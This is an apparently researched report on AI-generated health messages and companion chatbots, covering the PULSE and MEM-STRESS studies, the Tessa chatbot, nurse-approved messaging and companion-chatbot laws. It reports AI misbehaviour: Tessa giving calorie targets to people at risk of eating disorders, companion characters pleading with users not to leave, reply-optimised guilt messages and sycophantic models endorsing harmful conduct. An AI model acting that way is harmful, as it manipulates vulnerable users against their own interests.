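1. The model receives its instructions, Ruth's profile (including her diagnosis and treatment), a memory document about her and, if the test allows it, the diary entry.
2. It requests the summary and timeline, which show a four-hour trip and then an afternoon at home with little movement.
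3. It compares her screen time since three o'clock, 95 minutes, with her usual 40. Her screen time at that hour has a standard deviation of 25 minutes, so today's figure is 2.2 standard deviations above normal.
4. It retrieves ten or more similar cases from other participants, a step that the prompt requires.
5. It predicts her mood, whether she wants to change it and whether she is available, and adds its reasoning and a confidence between 0 and 1.
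6. Software then tells the model whether Ruth's survey showed that she both wanted to change her mood and was available. The model writes a sentence or two about the lesson into her memory document.

A prediction usually took six to twelve tool calls and 30 to 90 seconds. For comparison, the same model also made predictions without tools, in a single pass from a fixed summary of the day, a memory document and similar cases. Wang and colleagues tested both methods on 4,112 surveys from 50 people and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of "yes" and "no" moments that a method identifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5.

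| Prediction | Single pass, no diary | Tools, no diary | Single pass with diary | Tools with diary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to change their mood | 0.507 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.743 |
| Is available for support | 0.542 | 0.713 | 0.552 | 0.722 |
| Average, including good and bad mood | 0.515 | 0.637 | 0.601 | 0.725 |

The diary helped the tool-using model predict whether someone wanted to feel different, but made almost no difference when the model predicted availability. That makes sense, since people write about their feelings and rarely about whether they have ten minutes free. Phone data may therefore be more useful for deciding when a person can respond than whether they need help.

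The tools seem to have contributed more than extra computation, because running the single-pass model seven times and taking a majority vote barely narrowed the gap. But the model with tools also had more information, such as comparisons with the person's own normal range, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from letting it investigate. A much simpler classifier, trained on about 16,000 surveys from the other participants, averaged 0.664 with the diary, better than the single-pass language model. Replacing a conventional classifier with one call to a language model can therefore make predictions worse.

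### How often PULSE would be wrong

PULSE made fewer false alarms than the detector in Marta's example. With the diary, it wrongly flagged a bad mood at 16.9% of the moments when the person wasn't in one, and its balanced accuracy implies that it caught about 60% of bad moods. People reported a bad mood, by their own standards, in about 32% of surveys. Over 1,000 surveys, PULSE would therefore raise about 192 correct alarms and 115 false ones, so 63% of its alarms would be right. If it had the same error rates for a state that occurs only 5% of the time, such as acute distress, 16% of its alarms would be right.

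A program would also need to predict need and availability correctly at the same moment. If the errors in the two predictions are independent, and each prediction is equally accurate whether the true answer is "yes" or "no", the version with the diary would recognise about 54% of the moments when someone both wanted help and was free. Wang and colleagues did not test the two predictions together.

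The model's confidence could help a program decide when not to intervene. When the model predicted whether someone wanted to change their mood, its balanced accuracy rose from 65.5% when it was least confident to 92.2% when its confidence was at least 0.85. Only 348 predictions, about 8%, reached that level, so a program that acted on those alone would miss many opportunities.

The test used old records, so nobody received a message and we don't know whether better predictions would have helped anyone. Wang and colleagues hid diary entries that people had filled in. Predicting at those moments is easier than predicting when someone has ignored the survey, perhaps because the phone was off or in another room. The version without the latest diary entry could still use earlier survey answers, so a real program would have to keep sending surveys to maintain that record. The 50 people were 90%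 women and 94% White, so the results may not carry over to other groups.

Each prediction required sending about 88,000 tokens to a company's model. The researchers removed identifying details, but the data still described sleep, movement and phone habits, along with a medical history. The model also received other participants' records as examples. Whoever runs a commercial version would have to decide what happens to those records when someone leaves the program. Running a smaller model on the phone would avoid sending the data to a model provider, but no one has shown that such a model could match these results.

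### MEM-STRESS: sensor data as memory

*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests a chatbot that uses sensor data to choose what to say. It does not test sensor-based timing, because the conversations took place on a fixed schedule, every other day. Thirty adults used a chatbot with access to data from an Oura ring, which the study supplied if they did not already have one. Another 30 used a chatbot that remembered only their earlier conversations. Both groups had 13 sessions over four weeks, in which they wrote about a recent stressful event and talked it through. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1-mini and suggested exercises from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches skills for handling strong emotions.

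The ring produces about 160 measurements a day, too many to put in a prompt, so the system organizes them into three layers of memory. The episodic layer is the full record, which the chatbot never reads. The pattern layer contains a plain sentence about each measurement that compares the day before the session with the average of all earlier days and describes any change under 5% as stable. The semantic layer is a cautious interpretation that a language model writes from those sentences and a summary of past chats.

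If Marta slept 5 hours 24 minutes against her average of 7 hours 12 minutes, the pattern layer would record a 25% drop. If her resting heart rate were 62 instead of 60, the same layer would record no change. The semantic layer might then suggest that short sleep is making the deadline she mentioned on Monday harder to face.

The 5% cut-off is crude because some measurements vary more than others. Suppose Marta's sleep has a standard deviation of 50 minutes and she sleeps 30 minutes less than usual. That is a 7% fall, so MEM-STRESS would report it. PULSE's comparison tool would put it at 0.6 standard deviations below her usual sleep, which is ordinary variation for her.

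### A fall in stress that may not be due to the ring

Average perceived stress, on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 40, fell from 23.9 to 20.5 (14.2%) in the ring group and from 22.4 to 21.6 (3.6%) in the comparison group. Over 12 sessions, the ring group's score fell an estimated 2.3 points more than the comparison group's (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 4.8), but the difference was not statistically significant.

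The researchers assigned people to groups based on which flyer they had answered, whether a ring was available and how many places were left, rather than at random. One flyer invited people to try a smart ring, so it may have attracted people who expected the technology to help. The ring group also began with higher stress, and unusually high scores tend to drift back towards the average without any treatment. By the last questionnaire the groups were only about one point apart. People's mood improved during conversations with either chatbot, and it improved no more with the ring data than without it.

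In the ring group, 44.4% of participants praised the tailored responses, compared with 14.3% in the other group. Yet both groups rated the recommendations about the same, and most people in each found the suggestions generic or repetitive. The ring group also wrote less in their reflections and chats. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's account of participants' bodies may have replaced some of their own thinking.

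*Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026) presents EmBot, a chatbot that wearable data can trigger. MEM-STRESS does not include this trigger. EmBot's designers have so far used it in interviews with mental health experts and have yet to run a long trial.

### Being told how you feel

A program can use what it infers about someone's state to choose a better moment without telling them the inference. MEM-STRESS did tell people, so they saw its mistakes. Almost half of the ring group (48.1%) reported sensor or tracking problems, such as a run that the ring logged as swimming. The chatbot told one participant that their sleep was bad, although they had slept well and the ring's own score showed this.

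Other errors came from reading too much into correct data. When a participant blamed themselves for a few unproductive days, the chatbot pointed to signs of stress in their body. The participant replied that the energy "was spent on travel and tourism with my partner". Shimgekar and colleagues conclude that such data should be "a question, not a verdict". For example, the chatbot could ask, "Your ring shows more activity than usual; has something changed?" The person could then correct it, and it could remember the correction.

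Asking people how they feel can change how they feel. In *Fitting the Message to the Moment*, Rao, Taj and colleagues (2025) sent eight students GPT-4 messages for a week, based on events in their calendars. The software picked events at random, so students often got stress advice about things that did not worry them. One student described looking forward to an event, then getting a message that asked whether they were excited, anxious or both, and thinking "maybe, I am anxious about it." Another message offered an exercise for performing at a show that the student was only going to watch.

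These are a few people's reactions, and some participants welcomed being told. One in the ring group said the data helped them realise they could be stressed without noticing. A program can't predict which reaction it will get. With a detector like the one in Marta's example, five out of six messages beginning "You seem stressed" would reach her when she didn't want help. "Would a short break help?" does less harm when the timing is wrong, because it contains no claim about her.

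Storing people's body data and worries also creates a privacy problem that grows with each session. In the MEM-STRESS study, the university's agreement kept participants' data out of model training, and researchers stored names and email addresses separately. They also monitored conversations for signs of acute distress, which protects people in a crisis but lets someone else read what they confide. Shimgekar and colleagues recommend collecting only the data a chatbot uses (their chatbot never mentioned temperature) and letting people see and delete its memory. Deletion would have to cover all three layers, because erasing only the ring's readings would leave the model's written interpretation of them.

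## Tessa and the review of generated health messages

Participants in the MEM-STRESS study could tell when the chatbot was wrong about their own sleep. Bad health advice is harder to recognise, especially for someone whose illness makes it sound appealing, so a program that sends generated text needs a way to check it. Without such a check, the chatbot Tessa gave dieting advice to visitors to the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. NEDA removed Tessa from the site in May 2023.

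### The scripted Tessa

Tessa delivered Body Positive, a course of eight short text conversations for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one. Researchers at several universities adapted it from an online program in which human moderators encouraged participants, because moderators cost too much for a program meant to reach many people. The researchers wrote the conversations themselves, and X2AI, a company later renamed Cass, supplied the software.

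Some of Tessa's lines were unsafe even though they had been written in advance. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe how seven of them read users' transcripts every month for six months. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one answered, "When I was underweight and could see my bones", and Tessa congratulated her on recognising a moment of confidence. Another user gave "Don't eat" as a healthy eating goal, and Tessa praised the answer.

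The team replaced most of the praise with neutral thanks. It also used software that classified each user reply as positive, negative or unsure, so that Tessa could pick a more fitting prewritten response. From March 2020 the reviewers read another 26,305 lines of user comments and found only a few minor errors. All the reading took at most 60 hours, less than two seconds a line, so even skimming found many problems.

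Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, then compared the scripted program with a waiting list in a randomized trial. MDedge reported that symptoms fell by 0.29 standard deviations more in the chatbot group after three months, but the difference was gone after six. Women who had used Tessa had about twice the odds of remaining free of an eating disorder at both points.

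### The upgrade and the takedown

NEDA began offering Tessa on its website in February 2022 to visitors at risk of an eating disorder, but not to people who already seemed to have one. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), Cass added a generative AI component to its chatbots later that year, which let Tessa compose new answers. Cass and NEDA agree on this but disagree on most of the rest, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), which drew on interviews with both sides and the researchers.

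| Disputed point | NEDA and the researchers | Cass |
|---|---|---|
| Had NEDA agreed to the generative feature? | Nobody told NEDA, which would have refused | The contract covered it |
| Who wrote the advice, reported in October 2022, to eat "healthy" snacks instead of chips? | Not the researchers, according to Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team | It was prewritten text, not generated |
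| Did the generative feature break NEDA's guidelines before May 2023? | NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, did not know which event Cass meant | Yes, and Cass fixed it when NEDA reported it |

Outsiders can't settle the first point without the contract. The researchers' surprise seems genuine, though. Fortune's (2023) coverage on 31 May still included Fitzsimmons-Craft's description of a program with a limited number of responses.

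In late May, people went to NEDA's website to try Tessa after hearing that the organization was closing its helpline. One was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years. She asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, and its answer mentioned healthy eating habits. When she asked for more, it told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating no more than 2,000 calories a day, with a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving her screenshots.

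Thompson at first blamed a "bug" and said NEDA had seen nothing similar with more than 2,500 earlier users, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. But NEDA had forwarded the complaint about snacks seven months earlier. Michiel Rauws, who ran Cass, said the feature drew only on authoritative sources and its answers carried disclaimers. Tessa did recommend consulting a healthcare provider.

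Rauws may well be right about the sources, because the advice is standard for someone who wants to lose weight. By the usual rule of thumb, a pound of body fat holds about 3,500 calories, so a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories leads to a loss of one to two pounds a week. A reviewer checking the advice for accuracy would have approved it. It was dangerous because people vulnerable to eating disorders were likely to read it, and a calorie target can contribute to an eating disorder.

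Tessa gave this advice to people who had opened the chat and typed a question, so this was not system-initiated contact. The scripted version did send some reminders once a user had made contact. After the team added a new reminder in January 2020, a user who typed "STOP" and "NO MORE MESSAGES" kept receiving it, a fault directly relevant to JITAIs.

### What an upgrade does to the evidence

The trial tested prewritten text, so there was no evidence about the answers a model could later compose. Sharp, Torous and West (2023) argue in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* that results from a rule-based chatbot do not apply to a generative one, and that even a generative chatbot's results may no longer apply after a software upgrade.

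They also dispute that Tessa was ever purely rule-based, since it used AI to judge the mood of replies. They cite a cheerful response to a user who had written that she hated her appearance, but this is weak evidence because the response was a fixed line and the mood software was part of the repair. What matters for safety is whether the software can write new lines or can only choose among lines people have approved, as the original Tessa did.

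Commercial models also change without any decision by the health team. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* (2025) describes tests in which chatbots answered questions about eating and weight. Answers from one of them, Claude.AI, became more personable during data collection, probably because of updates. A team can guard against this by keeping the same model version where the provider allows it and repeating its safety tests before any change.

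Generated text can help people with eating disorders when researchers build and test it for that purpose. In a randomized trial, four weeks with the generative chatbot Therabot reduced eating disorder symptoms more than a waiting list did. But more than 70 specialists had spent over 100,000 hours developing it, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition* (2026), and few health programs could put in that much work. The body-image chatbot evaluated in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (2026) remains rule-based.

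### Who reads the messages, and when

Designers can control generated text in several ways, which differ mostly in how much of it a person has to read. Suppose Marta's program sends two messages a day to each of its 1,000 users.

| Method | What a person reads before sending | What the program gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A bank that a model writes and experts check in advance | Each text once | Any reference to the user's day |
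| A model choosing from a closed list of approved texts | Each text once | The same, and the model may choose badly |
| A person approving each message | 2,000 messages a day | Speed |
| Automatic filters on freshly generated text | Nothing, or only the messages that the filters flag | Protection from harm that the filters can't recognise |
| Free generation when the message is sent | Nothing | Any check before the user sees it |

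In *Behavioral Nudging With Generative AI for Content Development*, Harrison, Lapteva and Bibin (2024) show how easily a model can fill a message bank. They had GPT-3.5 write 1,150 text messages encouraging people with type 2 diabetes to take their medication. Of these, 89.9% were short enough and 80.7% were readable enough, so between 812 and 928 met both standards. The drafts were about as varied as an existing set of messages written for a similar purpose. A current model would probably produce fewer drafts that fail the length or readability standard.

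Harrison and colleagues left the safety review, which is the time-consuming part, to later research. At a minute per message, reading all 1,150 would take about 19 hours, but it would only need to be done once. Even 812 messages would last Marta more than a year at two a day, but tailoring would use them up faster. Five yes-or-no tailoring variables produce 32 situations, with only about 25 messages for each, so a user who is often in the same situation would soon see repeats.

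Software can do part of the checking. Calle, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-Driven Healthcare*, had older models write messages for people quitting smoking. One filter removed any message that shared too many word sequences with another, and a second removed those under six words. Tobacco treatment specialists then found the larger models' messages well written, accurate and persuasive.

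But one of the researchers' printed examples of output contains the sentence "Do not attempt to fight the urge to smoke". In context, this is sensible advice to breathe and let the craving pass. Someone glancing at a phone could take it as permission to light a cigarette, and neither filter would flag it.

With a closed list, the model only chooses which approved text to send at a given moment. It may choose badly, for example by congratulating someone on feeling confident when underweight. A closed list also rules out the specific replies that the Toronto students valued, unless the program inserts details such as a name or an appointment time into fixed slots.

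### Nurses who approve every message

The best long-term evidence on human approval of generated messages comes from a kidney transplant program at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Roller, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026, *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation*) used a language model to draft message templates, which clinicians and telemedicine staff revised. Fixed rules trigger a suggested message when, for example, a patient has not sent a blood pressure reading or has reported a temperature above 38°C. A nurse then sends, edits or discards the suggestion.

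Over 22 months the system made 22,157 suggestions, and staff used 75.9% of them, nearly always without changes.

| Type of message | Suggestions | Share used |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminders | 4,949 | 97.8% |
| Reminders to send missing measurements | 14,240 | 79.9% |
| Notices about abnormal values | 2,968 | 20.4% |

The system did worst on the highest-stakes messages. Nurses often had information that it lacked, such as a patient's chronically unusual readings or a recent phone call. It also worked from a copy of the hospital's database made at four each morning, so if a patient reported a fever at nine, the system would not make a suggestion until the next day, and by then a nurse had often telephoned.

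In the last months, staff used about 90% of suggestions. Roller and colleagues attribute the rise to growing familiarity and trust. Nurses may also have been checking less carefully, and the logs don't show which explanation is right. The risk is small here because clinicians had already approved the templates, but if nurses approved newly generated text with as little checking, their review would offer little protection against errors.

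Staff also sent more messages, up from fewer than 200 a month to more than 1,000. The study did not measure how patients responded. Some may have welcomed the extra messages, but earlier trials of repeated prompts give reason to check.

About 34 suggestions a day is manageable for three nurses, and in the Beijing dormitory trial one researcher could read every message before it went out. Marta's program would need someone to read 2,000 a day, which would take nearly 17 hours at 30 seconds each. Just-in-time messages also can't wait long for approval. A walking suggestion is useless if a nurse approves it 40 minutes after Marta's free 15 minutes began.

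### Filters and free generation

Automatic filters are fast enough to check a walking suggestion, but their usefulness depends on what they look for. Cass restricted its feature to authoritative sources. Shah and colleagues describe a similar safeguard, retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in an approved library and adds them to the prompt. They warn that a model can still misinterpret those passages. Tessa shows that a model can also repeat a good source accurately to someone for whom the advice is unsuitable.

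A program can't rely on knowing which users have an eating disorder. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that about 8% of women in Western countries have one and that fewer than a fifth of people who develop one receive treatment. Among 1,000 women in a walking program, about 80 might be affected, and more than 60 of them might have no treatment that would appear in a health record. A filter that blocks calorie targets and discussion of weight for everyone is safer, and a walking program loses very little by using it.

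If a model generates messages freely and without a filter, the team can only review them afterwards by reading logs, which works less well for notifications than for chat. The Tessa researchers spotted many faults because users objected or asked what Tessa meant, and Rauws said that Cass had fixed flaws within an hour of users pointing them out. But people usually swipe away a bad notification, so the team may never get a complaint.

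For most activity programs, a bank of checked messages with slots for details such as the time and the weather seems the best default. Generated text is worth its extra risk mainly when users write something that deserves an answer.

### When a reply or a reading suggests a crisis

A program that only sends suggestions can still receive signs of an emergency. Someone might answer a walking prompt with "I don't want to be here any more", or a wristband might record a racing heart during sleep.

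If people can reply, software has to check every reply, because a person in danger may assume that someone is there. When a user's language suggests self-harm, Shah and colleagues' coaching system sends a message directing them to professional or emergency help. That message should be fixed text that clinicians have approved, with a phone number that works where the user lives, since a generated message could give the wrong number. The program should also suspend its ordinary messages, so that the user doesn't receive a cheerful suggestion soon afterward. If nobody reads replies, the program should state this at the start and explain where to get help, as Body Positive's introduction did.

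The software will sometimes raise false alarms. One user told Tessa that she would move on from negative talk about her body because "I'm only hurting myself with these conversations". This triggered the crisis module and a question about whether she had thought about taking her life. She said no, but the exchange kept repeating itself for ten more lines until she wrote "I broke the bot" and left for good. The module was triggered nine times during the study, and Chan and colleagues kept it because it might catch a real crisis. The better fix is to have the program give the crisis number once, accept "no" and return to where the conversation stopped.

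Sensor readings are weaker evidence than a person's own words. At PULSE's error rates, only about one in six alarms for a state as rare as acute distress would be correct. So a message based on a reading should ask a question instead of announcing a crisis. For example, the Berlin template for a high temperature asks the patient whether the reading is correct or a typing error. Such a question is useful only if the data are current and someone is on duty to act on the answer.

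### Medical-device rules at the end of 2026

In the United States, regulation depends on what the maker intends the software to do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its nonbinding guidance *General Wellness* (2026) describes which low-risk health products it does not intend to regulate. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, with no link to diagnosing or treating a disease, is not a device. The policy also allows a product to promote physical activity to reduce the risk of high blood pressure, because doctors widely accept that link. It does not cover products that claim to treat an eating disorder or an anxiety disorder.

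This test doesn't depend on how the messages are written, so Marta's program would qualify whether it used templates or a language model. The FDA points out that qualifying is no evidence that a product is safe or effective. It also lists help with weight-loss goals as a wellness use, so the advice Maxwell received would have been unremarkable in a fitness app.

Freely generated messages could still take a product past the FDA's limits. For products that estimate body measurements such as heart rate, the FDA allows a notice that a professional's evaluation may be helpful. The notice must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. Approved text can stay within those limits every time, but a model might at some point write "this could be a heart rhythm problem".

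The FDA was still collecting opinions on generative software that does count as a medical device. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that acknowledged possible "unique risks" (FDA, 2026). The paper poses 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). It proposes stricter expectations for software that has more clinical significance and acts with more autonomy, according to the law firm Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach*. It also raises the idea of monitoring the underlying model after a product goes on sale, which would address the kind of change that made Tessa fail. By November the agency had received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, RAPS's *GenAI* reports.

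The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, also depends on a product's intended purpose, and it excludes software meant for lifestyle and well-being. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, which requires an assessment by an independent body before sale. Marta's walking program would therefore probably fall outside device rules in both the US and the EU, but a program that adjusted heart patients' exercise as part of their treatment probably would not.

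## Companion apps: repeated contact from a sender that profits from replies

A companion chatbot is a language model set up to act as a friend, partner or confidant. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025. Like a JITAI, a companion app can contact people unprompted, several times a day, with text written for one person. The two differ mainly in what the sender gains from a message. Marta's program has worked if she goes for a walk, whether or not she opens the app. When a companion app's user puts the phone away, the company loses a chance to show an advertisement or sell a subscription.

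### How a sender can learn to plead

Suppose Marta's program can send either of two messages. The figures are invented averages for people like her.

| | "Dry until four. Ten minutes round the block?" | "You've been quiet today. Did I do something wrong?" |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 10% | 30% |
| Time in the app afterwards | 10 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Extra steps in the next 30 minutes, compared with silence | +60 | −20 |

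Judged by replies, the second message is three times as good. Judged by steps, it does harm, because people sit down to answer it.

HeartSteps uses Thompson sampling to learn from step counts. If the same method learned from replies, it would soon favour whichever message got more of them. If one message got 5 replies in 50 tries and a guilt-inducing one got 15 in 50, it would choose the guilt-inducing one about 99% of the time. Nobody on the team has to decide to make users feel guilty. If a language model writes the messages and the software favours the kinds that get replies, guilt-inducing messages only have to appear a few times by chance for the software to start sending more of them.

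A company could mix the two goals by giving each message the score

score = extra steps + w × (share of people who reply),

where w is the number of steps that one reply is worth to the company. The first message scores 60 + 0.1w and the second −20 + 0.3w, so the second wins once w is above 400. A health service can set w to zero, while a company that lives on conversation has a reason to set it high. Health teams can make the same mistake by accident, because replies arrive within minutes and cost nothing to measure. Bloom's language model, for example, raised time in the app but not activity.

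Something similar can happen while a developer trains the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, explains that developers adjust models using people's feedback on their answers. This can teach models to flatter users and agree with them, which is known as sycophancy. The analysis describes a study in *Science* in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did. One conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility in a conflict or repair it. Yet people trusted such models more and were more willing to use them again.

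That result is a problem for anyone trying to protect users by tracking their trust. Users might trust a walking program more each week because it is getting better or because it tells them that skipping a walk was good for them, and only their step counts would distinguish the two.

### An audit of five companion apps

Rauh and colleagues audited five apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They began with a list of more than 130, kept those that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise a character, and chose the five with the most users.

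One researcher followed a script on a factory-reset phone. In the first round, the researcher opened an account and created a character, and in the second, went through everything in the app that was free. In the third, the researcher bought a subscription, tried the paid features and cancelled. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours, recorded any notifications, then reopened the app and sent a message. For the second and third rounds, two team members independently annotated the recordings of each app, then compared results.

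They looked for dark patterns, meaning design that steers people against their own interest, whether or not the designer intended it, and found 276. Of these, 87 hid, delayed or distorted information, 100 skewed the user's choices, and 89 fitted neither description. The totals per app range from 50 for Nomi to 63 for Replika. The group of 89 is the least certain, since the annotators disagreed about 11 of them, twice the average rate. Many of the 276, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny X for declining, have nothing to do with messages.

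Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for turning on notifications. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and users had to find at least four settings on two screens to stop them. It was often unclear whether a message came from an AI character or another human user. Replika, Linky and Paradot rewarded users for their first visit each day. All five apps studied nudged people to come back regularly, for example by expressing worry when they had been away.

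The researcher also told each character that the user was going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?", and Replika's also asked why. HiWaifu's sent a slightly guilt-inducing message but described the character walking away, and Paradot's sent only a picture of itself with a blank expression. Each is a single reply, so we don't know how often any of the characters would plead with a user to stay.

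The AI Accountability Lab's policy brief *AI Companions* (2026) treats the use of known dark patterns as sufficient evidence that designers meant to raise spending and engagement. This is convincing for rewards and notification settings, because someone had to build them. It is less convincing for the apps' pleas for users to stay. A language model trained on millions of human goodbyes might produce "please don't go" without being tuned to get replies, and the researchers could not see how the companies trained their models.

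The audit also can't show whether pleading works, because no ordinary user took part. In experiments reported in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that manipulative replies to a goodbye, such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something, kept people chatting. People stayed out of curiosity or anger more than enjoyment, and the same tactics made them more inclined to stop using the app. Rauh and colleagues also cite a finding by Kirk and colleagues that distress at separation increased with models that seek a relationship.

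Pleading seems to gain replies now but reduce goodwill later, much as an extra prompt in HeartSteps could raise steps at first and lower them in the following days. A company that measures only the current session will miss the later loss. But some users won't leave because they have become attached, and the company may never lose anything by pleading with them.

### When general assistants write first

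General assistants such as ChatGPT were not built as companions, but many people use them that way. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, cites a survey finding that 14% of American adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. The commission argues that it makes little sense for policy to separate "companions" from other chatbots, since the risks come from the same technology and design features.

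Some of these assistants have begun to contact people first. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that does research overnight and presents the results as one set of short updates a day. The research is based on the user's chats, feedback and any connected apps, such as a calendar, and users can turn the feature off. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was training the chatbots people create in its AI Studio to follow up on earlier conversations unprompted. A bot could write only to someone who had sent it at least five messages in the past 14 days, and it had to stop if its first follow-up got no answer. Meta bars teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves, according to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026).

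One bundle a day is a sensible limit for news, but it rules out just-in-time support. Meta's rule suits conversation, where silence usually means a lack of interest, but it would suit a JITAI poorly because people can act on a suggestion without replying. A health program needs a stopping rule based on what people do, such as pausing for a week after ten walking suggestions in a row with no increase in steps.

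### Companion chatbot laws at the end of 2026

China has the broadest rule, which since 15 July 2026 has covered services that simulate a human personality and sustain emotional interaction with users of any age. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026), Article 8 bars providers from "excessively catering to users" in ways that induce emotional dependence. It also bars them from using emotional manipulation to push people into decisions against their own interests. Providers must warn users when they detect overdependence and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

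The companies behind Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest AI apps, responded by closing user-built personas with about ten days' notice. Some users had modelled theirs on dead relatives. General-purpose features stayed because the rule exempts services that involve no sustained emotional interaction, such as question-answering tools and work assistants. Marta's walking suggestions should be exempt for the same reason. Bloom's cartoon bee is harder to classify because some users felt it was asking after them, and providers have to judge what counts as sustained emotional interaction.

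American law mostly protects minors. Laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027, and both restrict manipulative messages to users under 18. The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* requires reasonable measures against "unsolicited messages of simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment" when the user wants to end a conversation, cut down on use or delete the account. This would cover a reply like the one from Nomi's character if it were sent to a 15-year-old. It apparently would not cover an "I miss you" notification the next morning, unless the user had already tried to leave. A separate clause covers rewards meant to maximize the time a minor spends with the companion.

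Washington's law goes further in restricting system-initiated contact. The version in the Washington Legislature's *ESHB 2225* lists "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship" among the techniques that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* lists the same technique in its summary of the enacted law, along with excessive praise and simulated distress, loneliness or guilt.

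A coach that writes "I'm here if today was hard" to a teenager comes closer to offering companionship than one that writes "Time for your walk", but it is uncertain whether it legally counts as a companion. Washington's definition is based on human-like responses and the ability to sustain a relationship over several interactions, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026) describes Oregon's definition as narrower, with more exemptions. Almost any good coach remembers users and personalises its replies, but MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* warns that it is unclear whether either law covers systems that do so.

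California's first companion law, SB 243 (2025), requires companies to have a protocol for suicidal users and to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), SB 243 lacks those two states' stronger bans on manipulative engagement. The legislature filled much of that gap for children with SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family says ChatGPT played a part in his suicide.

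*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires companies to turn push notifications off by default for users under 18, and only a parent can turn them on. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from suggesting that a child needs to return frequently or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. These rules take effect on 1 July 2027. A company that does not determine its users' ages must treat everyone as a child, so adults could lose their notifications too.

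SB 1119 uses the definition from SB 243, which covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses to what users write, can meet their social needs and can sustain a relationship. Marta's program takes no written input, so the definition doesn't cover it even if a language model words the suggestions. It probably does cover Bloom's bee. The law lets a chatbot diagnose or treat a child if federal regulators oversee it as a medical device, but the limits on its notifications still apply.

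Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act in April 2026. ITIF reports that the bill would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and disable rewards and push notifications. JCOTS found that Congress had passed no chatbot law by August.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Limit on repeated contact | One-way walking suggestions | Chatting coach with a persona and memory |
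|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rule | In force | No design that induces dependence, at any age | Outside | Unclear |
| Oregon SB 1546 | From 1 January 2027 | No simulated distress when a minor tries to leave | Probably outside | Unclear |
| Washington HB 2225 | From 1 January 2027 | No prompting minors to return for companionship | Probably outside | Probably inside |
| California SB 1119 | Main duties from 1 July 2027 | Minors' notifications off unless a parent allows them | Outside | Probably inside |
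| CHATBOT Act | Proposed | Parents can disable notifications | Probably outside | Probably inside, for children |

### The case for narrower limits

ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, fears that companion-app laws will cover far more than companions. In its report, it argues that many bills fail to distinguish systems built to simulate a relationship from ordinary chatbots, and it asks for clear definitions with exemptions. It opposes government-set time limits and prefers to give parents the controls, because a feature that harms one child may benefit another. In April 2026, a business coalition made a related case against SB 1119 in a CalChamber letter, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), which opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. According to the committee's analysis of the parallel bill, AB 2023, the coalition objected that the rules were overly prescriptive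 and burdensome.

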